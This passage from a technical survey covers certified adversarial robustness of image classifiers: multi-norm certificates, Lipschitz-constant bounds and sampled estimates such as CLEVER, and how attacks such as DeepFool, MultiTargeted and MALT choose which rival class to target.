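On CIFAR-10 this greatly increased the ordinary error, which was only 23.3% for a network with plain training. The certified errors also don't test the hull formula itself, because Croce and Hein certified each ball separately with existing verifiers. They used the formula to design the penalty and choose the 1-norm radii.

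High certified error in the other methods doesn't always mean that attacks succeeded. One MNIST network, trained for provable robustness in the infinity-norm, had a certified error of 4.4% in that norm. At a 2-norm radius of 0.3, attacks fooled it on only 2.8% of images, but the verifier could not certify any. The network's infinity-norm certificate doesn't cover that radius either, because an infinity-norm radius of 0.1 guarantees a 2-norm radius of only 0.1.

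Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, acknowledged that their earlier method works only for small networks and relatively small radii. They applied the same geometry to larger radii for CIFAR-10, 12 in the 1-norm and 8/255 in the infinity-norm. The union of these balls guarantees a 2-norm radius of at most 0.2188, which is below the usual target of 0.5. The hull formula would give about 0.61, which is above the target. They conjectured that the formula holds approximately for neural networks, and trained only against 1-norm and infinity-norm attacks.

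The experiment started with a network trained against infinity-norm attacks. After three more passes through the data, its accuracy under 1-norm attacks rose from 7.7% to 48.7%. Under 2-norm attacks at radius 0.5, which the extra training didn't include, it rose from 59.8% to 68.1%. Accuracy under infinity-norm attacks fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. The 2-norm result fits the conjecture, but accuracy under attack doesn't certify robustness.

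*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, which aims for provable guarantees by training on worst-case bounds for the 2-norm and infinity-norm together. CURE also pushes the provable score gaps in the two norms to be similar, so that training for one norm does less damage to the other. Jiang and colleagues call it the first multi-norm certified training framework, although Croce and Hein's method is older.

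On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues used radii of 1.0 in the 1-norm, 0.5 in the 2-norm and 8/255 in the infinity-norm. A network trained only for the 2-norm was certifiably correct on 56.5% of images in that norm and on none in the infinity-norm. The norm inequalities allow for such a gap, since a 2-norm radius of 0.5 guarantees an infinity-norm radius of only 2.3/255. A network trained only for the infinity-norm was certifiably correct on 36.3% of images in that norm, but on only 3.5% in all three norms at once. The best version of CURE raised the figure for all three to 29.3%, but labelled only 40.2% of unaltered images correctly. Jiang and colleagues note that they enclose the 2-norm ball in a box when computing bounds, which makes the bounds less precise.

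Tests with attacks confirm that robustness in one norm transfers poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench and found that accuracy under the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under infinity-norm attacks alone. Models trained for the infinity-norm were consistently least accurate under 1-norm attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with a hundred classes, for a model that combines several specialised subnetworks. An image counts as correct only if it withstands attacks in all three norms. The better of the paper's two baselines reached 15.86%, and neither figure is certified.

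### Powers below one

For powers p between 0 and 1, the p-norm formula gives large sizes to changes spread over many coordinates. With p = 1/2, changing n colour values from 0 to 1 has size n², so changing eight values has size 64. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by only 1/255 has size about 37,000.

In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓ_p Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi (2022) certified radii for p below 1. A simple way to get such a radius is to convert a 1-norm radius R. Since $\|\delta\|_p \ge \|\delta\|_1$, R is also a certified radius for p. If every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1, no coordinate can change by more than 1, so $|\delta_i|^p \ge |\delta_i|$ and $\|\delta\|_p \ge \|\delta\|_1^{1/p}$. The certified radius is then the larger of R and $R^{1/p}$. For p = 1/2, a 1-norm radius of 6 becomes 36.

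Levine and Feizi improve on this with a smoothed classifier designed for the chosen p. They divide the brightness range of each coordinate into bins at a random offset, and the base classifier receives only the edges of the bin that each value falls into. With bins of a fixed width Λ, the chance that an edge separates two values is proportional to the difference between them, up to a difference of Λ. This gives a certificate in the 1-norm. Levine and Feizi instead vary the width at random so that for a difference of $|\delta_i|$ the chance is $|\delta_i|^p/\alpha$, where α ≥ 1 sets the strength of the smoothing.

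If no coordinate crosses an edge, the base classifier receives the same information as before. Each smoothed score, which lies between 0 and 1, can therefore change by at most $\sum_i|\delta_i|^p/\alpha$. The gap between two scores shrinks by at most twice that, so a gap of m gives a certified radius of $(\alpha m/2)^{1/p}$.

Image files store brightness in a limited number of levels, so there are finitely many possible bins. Levine and Feizi link the random choices across coordinates, which leaves few enough cases to compute the average exactly. Their certificates are therefore deterministic, but this version works only for inputs with bounded, discrete values.

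On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's best models were correct and certified on 42.3% of images at a radius of 40 for p = 1/2, compared with 28.7% for conversion from the 1-norm. At a radius of 720 for p = 1/3, the figures were 20.8% and 6.1%. The method does not extend to p above 1 because the chance of separation must be a concave function of the difference, so it never rises faster as the difference grows. Levine and Feizi knew of no practical attacks with p below 1 and presented the work as a precaution.

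### What "norm-independent" can mean

Kao and colleagues describe their guarantee as norm-independent, which is accurate if they mean that a positive radius exists whichever norm is used. The infinity-norm radius is a valid radius for every p.

That number can be a very poor guide to the other radii. In the earlier example where the dog score is the sum of the coordinates, an all-black ImageNet photograph has a radius of about 0.000003 in the infinity-norm, 0.0013 in the 2-norm and 0.5 in the 1-norm.

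A method can also apply to many norms but give a different radius in each. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula for a certified radius in any p-norm, but the formula's Lipschitz constant and a numerical factor both depend on p. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) calls its smoothing method universal because it works with several kinds of noise and several norms. In its experiments, Laplace noise gave the best trade-off between accuracy and radius for the 1-norm, and Gaussian noise did for the infinity-norm.

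Even the ranking of inputs by robustness can depend on the norm. The toy picture (0.78, 0.1) has a radius of 0.28 in both the 2-norm and the infinity-norm. The picture (0.8, 0.3) has a radius of 0.3 in the 2-norm and 0.25 in the infinity-norm, so it is more robust than the first picture in the 2-norm but less robust in the infinity-norm.

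## From score gap to radius: slopes and dual norms

Continuity keeps the score gap positive near an input, but it takes a bound on the slope to limit how fast the gap can shrink. If cat leads by 0.3 and the lead can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, the label can't change within a distance of 0.15.

### The distance to a flat boundary

The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose slopes are the same everywhere. Each score is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant:

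$$f_j(x) = \langle w_j, x\rangle + b_j.$$

Here $w_j$ is the list of weights for class j, and the angle brackets mean that we multiply the two lists coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. Let c be the predicted class. A perturbation δ changes its lead over class j by $\langle w_c - w_j, \delta\rangle$, and Hölder's inequality limits the size of that change:

$$|\langle w_c - w_j, \delta\rangle| \;\le\; \|w_c - w_j\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

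The dual exponent q is 2 for p = 2, 1 for p = infinity, and infinity for p = 1. To close the lead, δ must therefore satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_p \;\ge\; \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_c - w_j\|_q}.$$

Some perturbation always attains equality, so the right-hand side is the exact distance to the boundary with class j. In the 2-norm, this perturbation points opposite to the weight difference $w_c - w_j$. In the infinity-norm, it changes every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that shrinks class c's lead over class j. In the 1-norm, it changes only one coordinate, where the two weights differ most. In each norm, the true radius is the smallest of these distances over all the other classes.

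In the toy classifier, the weights for cat and dog are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their difference is (1, −1). Its 1-norm is 2, its 2-norm is √2 and its infinity-norm is 1. At (0.8, 0.3), cat leads dog by 0.5. The nearest tie with dog is therefore 0.5/2 = 0.25 away in the infinity-norm, 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 away in the 2-norm and 0.5 away in the 1-norm.

The nearest tie can lie outside the cube of valid images. Suppose cat leads fox by x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. At (0.8, 0.1) the lead is 0.4, and the formula gives a 2-norm distance of 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28. But the nearest tie is at (0.6, −0.1), which isn't a valid image because no pixel can have negative brightness. The nearest valid tie is at (0.5, 0), about 0.32 away, so the formula still gives a safe lower bound. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives fast algorithms that find the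 nearest valid tie of a linear classifier for p = 1, 2 and infinity.

### Curved boundaries

Their main result, Theorem 2.1, extends the bound to any classifier whose scores have continuous derivatives. The gradient $\nabla f_j(y)$ lists the slopes of score j at the point y, one for each coordinate. In a linear classifier it equals $w_j$ everywhere, while in a neural network it varies from point to point. Let $S_j(R)$ be the steepest slope of the lead over class j within p-norm distance R of x, that is, the largest q-norm of $\nabla f_c - \nabla f_j$ there. The label stays the same for every δ with

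$$\|\delta\|_p \;<\; \max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{R,\;\; \min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{S_j(R)}\right\}.$$

(The printed theorem has ≤, which can include a tie at exactly that distance.)

To prove this, we track the lead over class j along the straight line from x to x + δ. At each point, Hölder's inequality limits how fast the lead can fall, as in the linear case. The lead therefore falls by at most the largest q-norm of its gradient along the line, times the p-norm of δ. It can't reach zero unless the p-norm of δ is at least the initial lead divided by that largest gradient norm.

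The inner minimum runs over j because an untargeted attacker may pick any class. The radius is capped at R because the slope bound covers only the ball of radius R, and the scores could change sharply just outside it. Increasing R raises the cap but may bring steeper slopes into the ball. The theorem holds for every R, so one can choose the R that gives the largest guaranteed radius, which Hein and Andriushchenko find by binary search.

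For example, suppose a classifier gives a two-pixel picture (x₁, x₂) a cat score of x₁² + x₂² and a fox score of 0.5. At (0.8, 0.6), cat scores 1 and leads by 0.5. The gradient of the lead at (y₁, y₂) is (2y₁, 2y₂).

For the 2-norm, the steepest slope within distance R is 2(1 + R). The guaranteed radius is the smaller of R and the ratio of the score gap, 0.5, to this slope. With R = 0.1, the ratio is 0.5/2.2 ≈ 0.23, so the guarantee is 0.1. With R = 0.5, the ratio is 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17, so the guarantee is about 0.17. The guarantee is largest at R ≈ 0.207, where the ratio equals R. For the infinity-norm, we measure the gradient in the 1-norm, and its largest value within distance R is 2(1.4 + 2R). The best R is then about 0.147.

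The decision boundary here is an arc of a circle, so we can also compute the true radii, which are 0.293 in the 2-norm and 0.210 in the infinity-norm. The theorem certifies about 70% of each radius.

### Global and local Lipschitz constants

A bound on the slope over all inputs is a global Lipschitz constant, and a bound over a ball around one input is a local one. In the example, the lead is steepest at the corner (1, 1) of the cube, where its 2-norm slope is about 2.83. Dividing the lead at the input by this slope gives a radius of 0.177 instead of 0.207.

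The difference can be much larger in a network. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The transitions determine the global constant, which applies even to inputs far from them.

They compared the local and global guarantees in networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, computing the global constant by multiplying bounds for the two layers. The global constant always gave a smaller radius than the local bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of the global radius to the local one averaged 0.13 for a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The ratio was highest, at 0.69, for an MNIST network trained without regularisation.

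The theorem benefits partly from bounding the slope of the difference between two scores. If the cat and fox scores rise and fall together, each can be steep while the gap between them hardly changes. Bounding each score separately doesn't account for this shared movement.

The local constants in that comparison were upper bounds. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, compute the exact value for perturbations in the 1-norm or the infinity-norm by solving an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The running time grows exponentially in the worst case, and they don't expect the method to scale to large image classifiers. Stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound.

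They also showed that approximating the constant is at least as hard as approximating the size of a graph's largest independent set, meaning the largest set of points with no two linked. That size is one of the hardest quantities to approximate, so a fast algorithm that guarantees a good approximation of the constant is unlikely to exist.

### CLEVER: estimating the slope from samples

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that Hein and Andriushchenko's bound follows from Lipschitz continuity alone and also holds for ReLU networks. For large networks, it proposed a score, CLEVER, that replaces the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope in the formula, with a statistical estimate.

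To compute CLEVER for one image and one target class, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around the image. They computed the q-norm of the score gap's gradient at each point and kept the largest value from each batch. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 maxima and used that upper end as their estimate of the steepest slope. CLEVER is the score gap at the image divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

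The CLEVER score was usually smaller than the perturbations that attacks found, as a lower bound should be. But for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, it was larger than the perturbation from a successful 2-norm attack on 25% of images when the target was the least likely class, and on 15% when it was the runner-up. For the other two ImageNet networks, the figure was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. Still, the score is not a lower bound for those images, because each has an adversarial example inside the radius it gives.

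Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds every input to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary, fragile network. The scores then change only in jumps between levels, so the slope at a random sample is almost surely zero, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

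A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with steep, narrow ramps. The theory behind CLEVER covers this version, but the samples can still miss the ramps. For a single pixel, if the ramps take up a millionth of the brightness range, all 512,000 samples miss them about 60% of the time, and the chance is higher for narrower ramps.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. They can skip the rounding step and compute the gradients of the network that follows it, since rounding barely changes the image. In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, reducing the colour depth from eight bits to three did not inflate the score. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102.

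This answers the staircase example if the evaluator knows about the staircase. The general objection remains, because the steepest slope is still estimated from a sample.

The reply also introduced a second-order version of the bound, which uses the exact slope at the input and a limit on how fast the slope changes. In the example with x₁² + x₂², this version raises the certified 2-norm radius from 0.207 to 0.225. For real networks, Weng and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling too.

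### Networks with a known constant

Another approach is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. The layers act one after another, so multiplying their constants gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. In the 2-norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and the constant of the ReLU is 1.

This product can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply. Designers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each has a constant of 1, and so does any product of them.

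Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get such layers. The first adds a penalty during training, which can push the matrices towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. The second computes each matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula whose result always has a constant of at most 1. The third changes the training algorithm so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

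Once the constant L is known, a certificate takes one forward pass, the same computation that produces the scores. For a network that turns a perturbation of p-norm r into a change of p-norm at most Lr in its list of scores, the certified radius is

$$\frac{\text{score gap}}{2^{1/q}\,L}.$$

The factor $2^{1/q}$ comes from applying Hölder's inequality to the score gap. The gap is one score minus another, so its weight vector is (1, −1), whose q-norm is $2^{1/q}$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, likewise uses the same p-norm for inputs and scores. The toy classifier has L = 1 and a gap of 0.3 at (0.8, 0.3), so the certified 2-norm radius there is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21. This is larger than the 0.15 we get by letting both scores change by the full r at once.

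A small L alone doesn't make a network robust, because halving every score halves both L and the gap. Training also has to widen the gap while L stays fixed. A common loss function penalises every training image whose correct class leads by less than √2Lε, the lead needed for a certificate at a 2-norm radius of ε. Another method, GloRo, adds an artificial class whose score is the second-highest score plus √2Lε. The network then has a certificate at radius ε exactly when the top class scores higher than the artificial class.

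Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 image to illustrate why the score gap alone is a poor guide to stability. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 on this image, but the gap fell to zero within a 2-norm distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

The constraint rules out some standard components. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies parts of its input by each other, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. The slope is bounded on a bounded set of inputs, but that bound may be too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

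Errors in the software can also invalidate a certificate. Many programs compute the largest stretching factor of a matrix with the power method, which approaches the answer from below. Stopping it early gives a constant that is too small, which makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the program certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius.

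Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program. The program computes in exact arithmetic, but its certificates can fail because the network itself rounds. An adversary who chooses the network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. To account for rounding, Murray keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and separately bounds the effect of rounding over the whole ball. If rounding changes each score by at most η, one subtracts 2η from the gap before dividing.

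### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Global Lipschitz constants give much better guarantees for networks designed around them than for networks with ordinary training. Hein and Andriushchenko expected these constants to be too coarse for deep networks, which was reasonable for ordinary training.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to two billion parameters by updating orthogonal matrices directly. Their network replaces convolutions with a one-position shift of some of its features, which lets neighbouring parts of the image interact without changing any lengths. The table compares it with BRONet, a 2025 network, using figures from *LipNeXt*. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at the given radius.

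| Dataset | 2-norm radius | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, certified | LipNeXt, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.0% | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | 22.4% | 41.0% |

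The radius 36/255 is about 0.14. For ImageNet, LipNeXt uses a separate model for each radius, and the model for radius 1 loses 16 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

Part of these results comes from extra training images. Both networks used artificially generated images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, these images raised the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 36/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs in 200 classes, neither network used generated images, and both remain behind the 37.0% that Hu and colleagues reached with them in 2023. On ImageNet, only BRONet used generated images.

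LipNeXt's training algorithm approximates each update, so the matrices drift slightly away from orthogonality, and a correction restores it after each pass through the data. The network also trains with 16-bit numbers. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of LipNeXt's constant therefore depends on numerical precision throughout the process.

### Using a constant in the wrong norm

All the accuracies in the table are for the 2-norm. Dividing a gap by a constant for the wrong norm can produce a false certificate.

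In the earlier example where the dog score is the sum of the coordinates, cat's lead has a slope of −1 in each of the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet photograph. The gradient's 2-norm is about 388 and its 1-norm is 150,528. Dividing the gap by the 2-norm instead of the 1-norm would overstate the infinity-norm radius by a factor of about 388.

The mistake is harmless in the other direction, because an infinity-norm radius is valid in every p-norm.

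LipNeXt's Euclidean radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 converts to an infinity-norm radius of only about 0.65/255. Its radius of 1 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph converts to about 0.66/255. By comparison, the RobustBench attacks on CIFAR-10 may change every colour value by up to 8/255.

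## When the runner-up class is the nearest one to attack

The true radius at an input is the distance to the closest decision boundary between the predicted class and any other class. A classifier with a thousand classes has 999 such boundaries to measure at each input. Kao and colleagues measure only the boundary with the runner-up, which they call "the easiest target for attackers". They assume that the closest point on the decision boundary is a tie between the top two classes, and the equations they solve to compute a radius depend on this assumption. Some attacks described as untargeted also aim at the second most likely class, as Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*.

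The "easiest" class to attack can mean the one with the smallest score gap or the one with the nearest boundary. The runner-up has the smallest gap by definition, but its boundary may not be the nearest, because the distance also depends on how fast the gap shrinks as the input changes. At the toy picture (0.8, 0.3), for instance, fox is the runner-up, but dog's boundary is nearer in the infinity-norm.

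The exact distance to the boundary where cat and the runner-up tie is never less than the true radius, because cat is not the only top-scoring class there. If another class is nearer, the true radius is smaller, so treating the runner-up as the nearest class overstates the radius.

### When checking the runner-up is enough

With two classes, the runner-up is the only rival, so it is also the nearest class.

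With more classes, the answer depends on how the certificate works. Let c be the predicted class, and let $r_j$ be the distance from x to the nearest input at which class j ties with c or beats it. The true radius is the smallest $r_j$. Suppose a proof shows that for every rival class j,

$$r_j \;\ge\; \varphi\bigl(f_j(x)\bigr),$$

where φ is the same function for every rival and never increases as the rival's score rises. Then

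$$\min_{j\neq c} r_j \;\ge\; \min_{j\neq c}\varphi\bigl(f_j(x)\bigr) \;=\; \varphi\Bigl(\max_{j\neq c} f_j(x)\Bigr).$$

The maximum on the right is the runner-up's score, so one calculation covers every class.

For a network with a known Lipschitz constant, the runner-up class has the smallest certified distance, because every class's score gap is divided by the same number and the runner-up has the smallest gap. The same is true for Gaussian smoothing, because the certified distance is the same decreasing function of every other class's probability and the runner-up has the highest of those probabilities.

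Under this condition the radius is valid even where the runner-up is not the nearest class. For the toy classifier in the infinity-norm, the certificate divides each gap by 2. At (0.8, 0.3) this gives certified distances of 0.15 for fox, the runner-up, and 0.25 for dog. The true distances are 0.3 for fox and 0.25 for dog, so dog is nearer, but a radius of 0.15 is still valid against both.

The argument fails if each class has its own slope, because dividing the runner-up's gap by its slope gives no guarantee about the other classes. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem therefore takes the minimum over all the rivals.

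The runner-up is the nearest class at every input if a linear classifier meets a stronger condition, that the weight differences between all pairs of classes have the same dual norm. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) states this condition for the last layer of a network. Every gap is then divided by the same number, so the smallest gap corresponds to the smallest distance. The toy classifier meets the condition for 1-norm perturbations, because its weight differences (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all have an infinity-norm of 1, but it doesn't meet it for 2-norm or infinity-norm perturbations.

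In a deep network, the condition applies to distances between features, the inputs to the last layer. The earlier layers may stretch some directions more than others, so the nearest class in feature space may not be the nearest one for an attacker who changes pixels.

### A counterexample with four pixels

Suppose a linear classifier labels a four-pixel picture as class A, and each pixel has brightness 0.5. A's score leads B's by 0.9 and C's by 1.0. A's weights minus B's are (1, 1, 1, 1), and A's weights minus C's are (2.5, 0, 0, 0). Darkening any pixel therefore reduces the lead over B, but only the first pixel affects the lead over C.

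The distance to each boundary is the gap divided by the dual norm of the weight difference:

| Norm of the perturbation | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 0.9/1 = 0.9 | 1.0/2.5 = 0.4 | C |
| 2-norm | 0.9/2 = 0.45 | 1.0/2.5 = 0.4 | C |
| Infinity-norm | 0.9/4 = 0.225 | 1.0/2.5 = 0.4 | B |

Scores don't depend on the norm, so B is always the runner-up, but the nearest class does depend on the norm. In the 1-norm, the nearest class is C, and measuring only the boundary with B would give a radius of 0.9, more than twice the true radius of 0.4. For example, darkening the first pixel by 0.41 reduces the lead over C to 1.0 − 1.025 = −0.025, so the label changes to C. In the infinity-norm, B is the nearest class because the attacker can change all four pixels by the full radius at once. Darkening each by 0.225 removes the lead of 0.9 over B.

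C is nearer than B whenever C's slope exceeds B's by a larger factor than C's gap exceeds B's. C's gap is 11% larger than B's, so a slope slightly more than 11% steeper is enough. The runner-up's distance can overestimate the distance to the nearest class by any factor. If the first pixel's weight difference for C were 100 instead of 2.5, C would be 0.01 away in every norm, and the distances to B would stay the same.

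Using a single slope bound for both classes avoids the error. In the 2-norm, the steeper slope is 2.5, which gives a radius of 0.9/2.5 = 0.36, below the true radius of 0.4.

The shared bound also limits how many classes we need to check. Suppose no class has a 2-norm slope above 2.5. Once we know that B is 0.45 away, we can ignore every class with a gap above 2.5 × 0.45 = 1.125, because even with a slope of 2.5 it would be further away than B. C's gap is 1.0, so we still have to check it.

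### Dividing the gap by the slope

In a neural network the slopes change from point to point, so one division no longer gives the exact distance. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeats the division at each step. It treats every score as linear around the current point, picks the class with the smallest ratio of gap to slope, and moves to that class's estimated boundary. It then recalculates the ratios and continues until the label changes, so the class it moves toward can change between steps. For other p-norms, it measures the slopes in the dual norm.

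On the four-pixel picture, the first step finds the nearest class, which is C in the 2-norm and B in the infinity-norm. When the boundary is curved, the choice that looks best at one step can lead to a larger total perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that their method is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so its result is an upper bound on the true radius.

The bound was tighter than those from earlier attacks. For one CIFAR-10 network, the 2-norm of DeepFool's perturbation averaged 3.0% of the image's, compared with 3.9% for a slower optimisation method and 13% for a single-step attack. But the attacks differ in more than their choice of class, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by the slope.

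*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the same rule in a proof about robustness. It calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and assumes that the adversary picks the smallest distance.

### Trying every class

An evaluator can also target each wrong class separately, without predicting which is nearest. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) calls this MultiTargeted and compares it with ordinary untargeted attacks. Many untargeted attacks try to raise the score of the wrong class that scores highest at the current point. That class may not be the runner-up at the original input, and the attack may not be able to reach it.

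For example, suppose a picture is one pixel with brightness x = 0.5, which an attacker may change by at most 0.3. Cat always scores 1, dog scores x + 0.1 and fox scores 1.5 − 2x. Dog is the runner-up with 0.6, but its score doesn't reach 1 until x = 0.9, which is outside the allowed range. Fox scores only 0.5, but its score reaches 1 at x = 0.25, which is inside the range. Dog outscores fox wherever x is above about 0.47, so a search that starts there and raises the leading rival's score brightens the pixel to the limit and fails. With two random starting points in the allowed range, both searches fail about 31% of the time. A separate search for fox always succeeds.

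Gowal and colleagues measured how often this happens with random linear classifiers that had one input and three classes, with weights and biases drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They allowed the input to change by up to 1 and considered only inputs whose label could change within that range. Over a million repetitions, an ordinary attack with two random starts succeeded 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both other classes could be reached within that range, but succeeded only 92.39% of the time when only one could.

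MultiTargeted succeeded every time, as the paper's Theorem 3.1 predicts. If the scores are linear and the set of allowed perturbations is convex, one search per rival class is enough to find a label-changing perturbation whenever one exists. The gap between the predicted class's score and a fixed rival's score is then linear, so a search that keeps reducing it can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. A search that reduces the gap to the current top rival can get stuck, because that rival can change from point to point and the gap is then no longer linear.

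The advantage was smaller on real networks, which are not linear. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of gradient calculations, the MultiTargeted attack, which tries every class, reduced one network's accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% under the ordinary attack. For another network, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. On MNIST the ordinary attack was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network was far from linear around its test images, so random starts mattered more than the choice of class.

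*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports similar differences. An attack that targeted whichever rival class currently scored highest succeeded on 49.13% of CIFAR-10 images, while separate searches for each class succeeded on 51.36%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 74.55% and 76.52%. Some of the gain may come from running more searches rather than from choosing better classes.

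Both papers also found that targeting a few high-scoring classes accounts for most of an attack's success. On three ImageNet networks, MultiTargeted outperformed the ordinary attack once it included the two highest-scoring rivals. Gao and colleagues built a faster attack that tries only a few top-scoring classes, one after another, and it performed comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the computing time. These results support targeting a short list of rivals, but not the runner-up alone.

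### Classes outside the top nine

The nearest class can score well below the runner-up. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) take the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, divide each one's score gap from the predicted class by the slope of that gap at the original image, and attack the nine classes with the smallest ratios. They apply DeepFool's rule only once, at the start.

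MALT was compared with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of which target nine wrong classes one at a time, in order of score. Those nine are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 990 more.

MALT found adversarial examples for ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack had failed. It succeeded on one photograph by targeting the class ranked 18th by score, and on another by targeting the class ranked 52nd. The attacks had an infinity-norm budget of 4/255, so the true radius for these photographs is at most 4/255, although a search limited to the top nine classes found no adversarial example within that distance. The failed searches don't prove that all nine classes were out of reach, so the 18th and 52nd classes need not be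 the nearest ones.

Such images were rare. Across four CIFAR-100 networks and five ImageNet networks, all trained for robustness, MALT lowered accuracy under attack by 0 to 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. With test sets of 10,000 and 5,000 images, that is at most seven additional images per CIFAR-100 network and three per ImageNet network. MALT also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. Its larger advantage was that it ran about five times faster on ImageNet.

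The nine highest-scoring classes are nearly always enough to decide whether an image has an adversarial example within the budget. For one network, including all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the ranking instead of the top 100 left the result unchanged at 59.84%.

The near-tie between AutoAttack and MALT is weak support for the assumption of Kao and colleagues. AutoAttack tries nine classes, so the result doesn't show how well an attack on the runner-up alone would do. A test with a fixed budget also counts an image as broken whichever class breaks it. The runner-up could be within 4/255 while another class is much nearer, and both attacks would still be counted as successful.

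Melamed and colleagues derive their ranking for perturbations measured in the 2-norm, but the budgets in these tests are in the infinity-norm. In the four-pixel example, the two norms give different nearest classes. For an infinity-norm budget, the ranking should use the 1-norm of the slopes, as DeepFool's infinity-norm version does.

The ranking also relies on the slopes not changing much between the image and the boundary. Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In their experiments on larger networks, the slopes changed very little in random directions and more in adversarial ones. They also observed that the scores looked less linear for one of the photographs that AutoAttack had failed on. The estimate of the nearest class may therefore be least reliable for the images that are hardest to attack.

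### Several classes close to one image

The choice of class matters more if several boundaries are about equally far away, because a small difference in slope can then decide which is nearest. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation in the 2-norm that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next.

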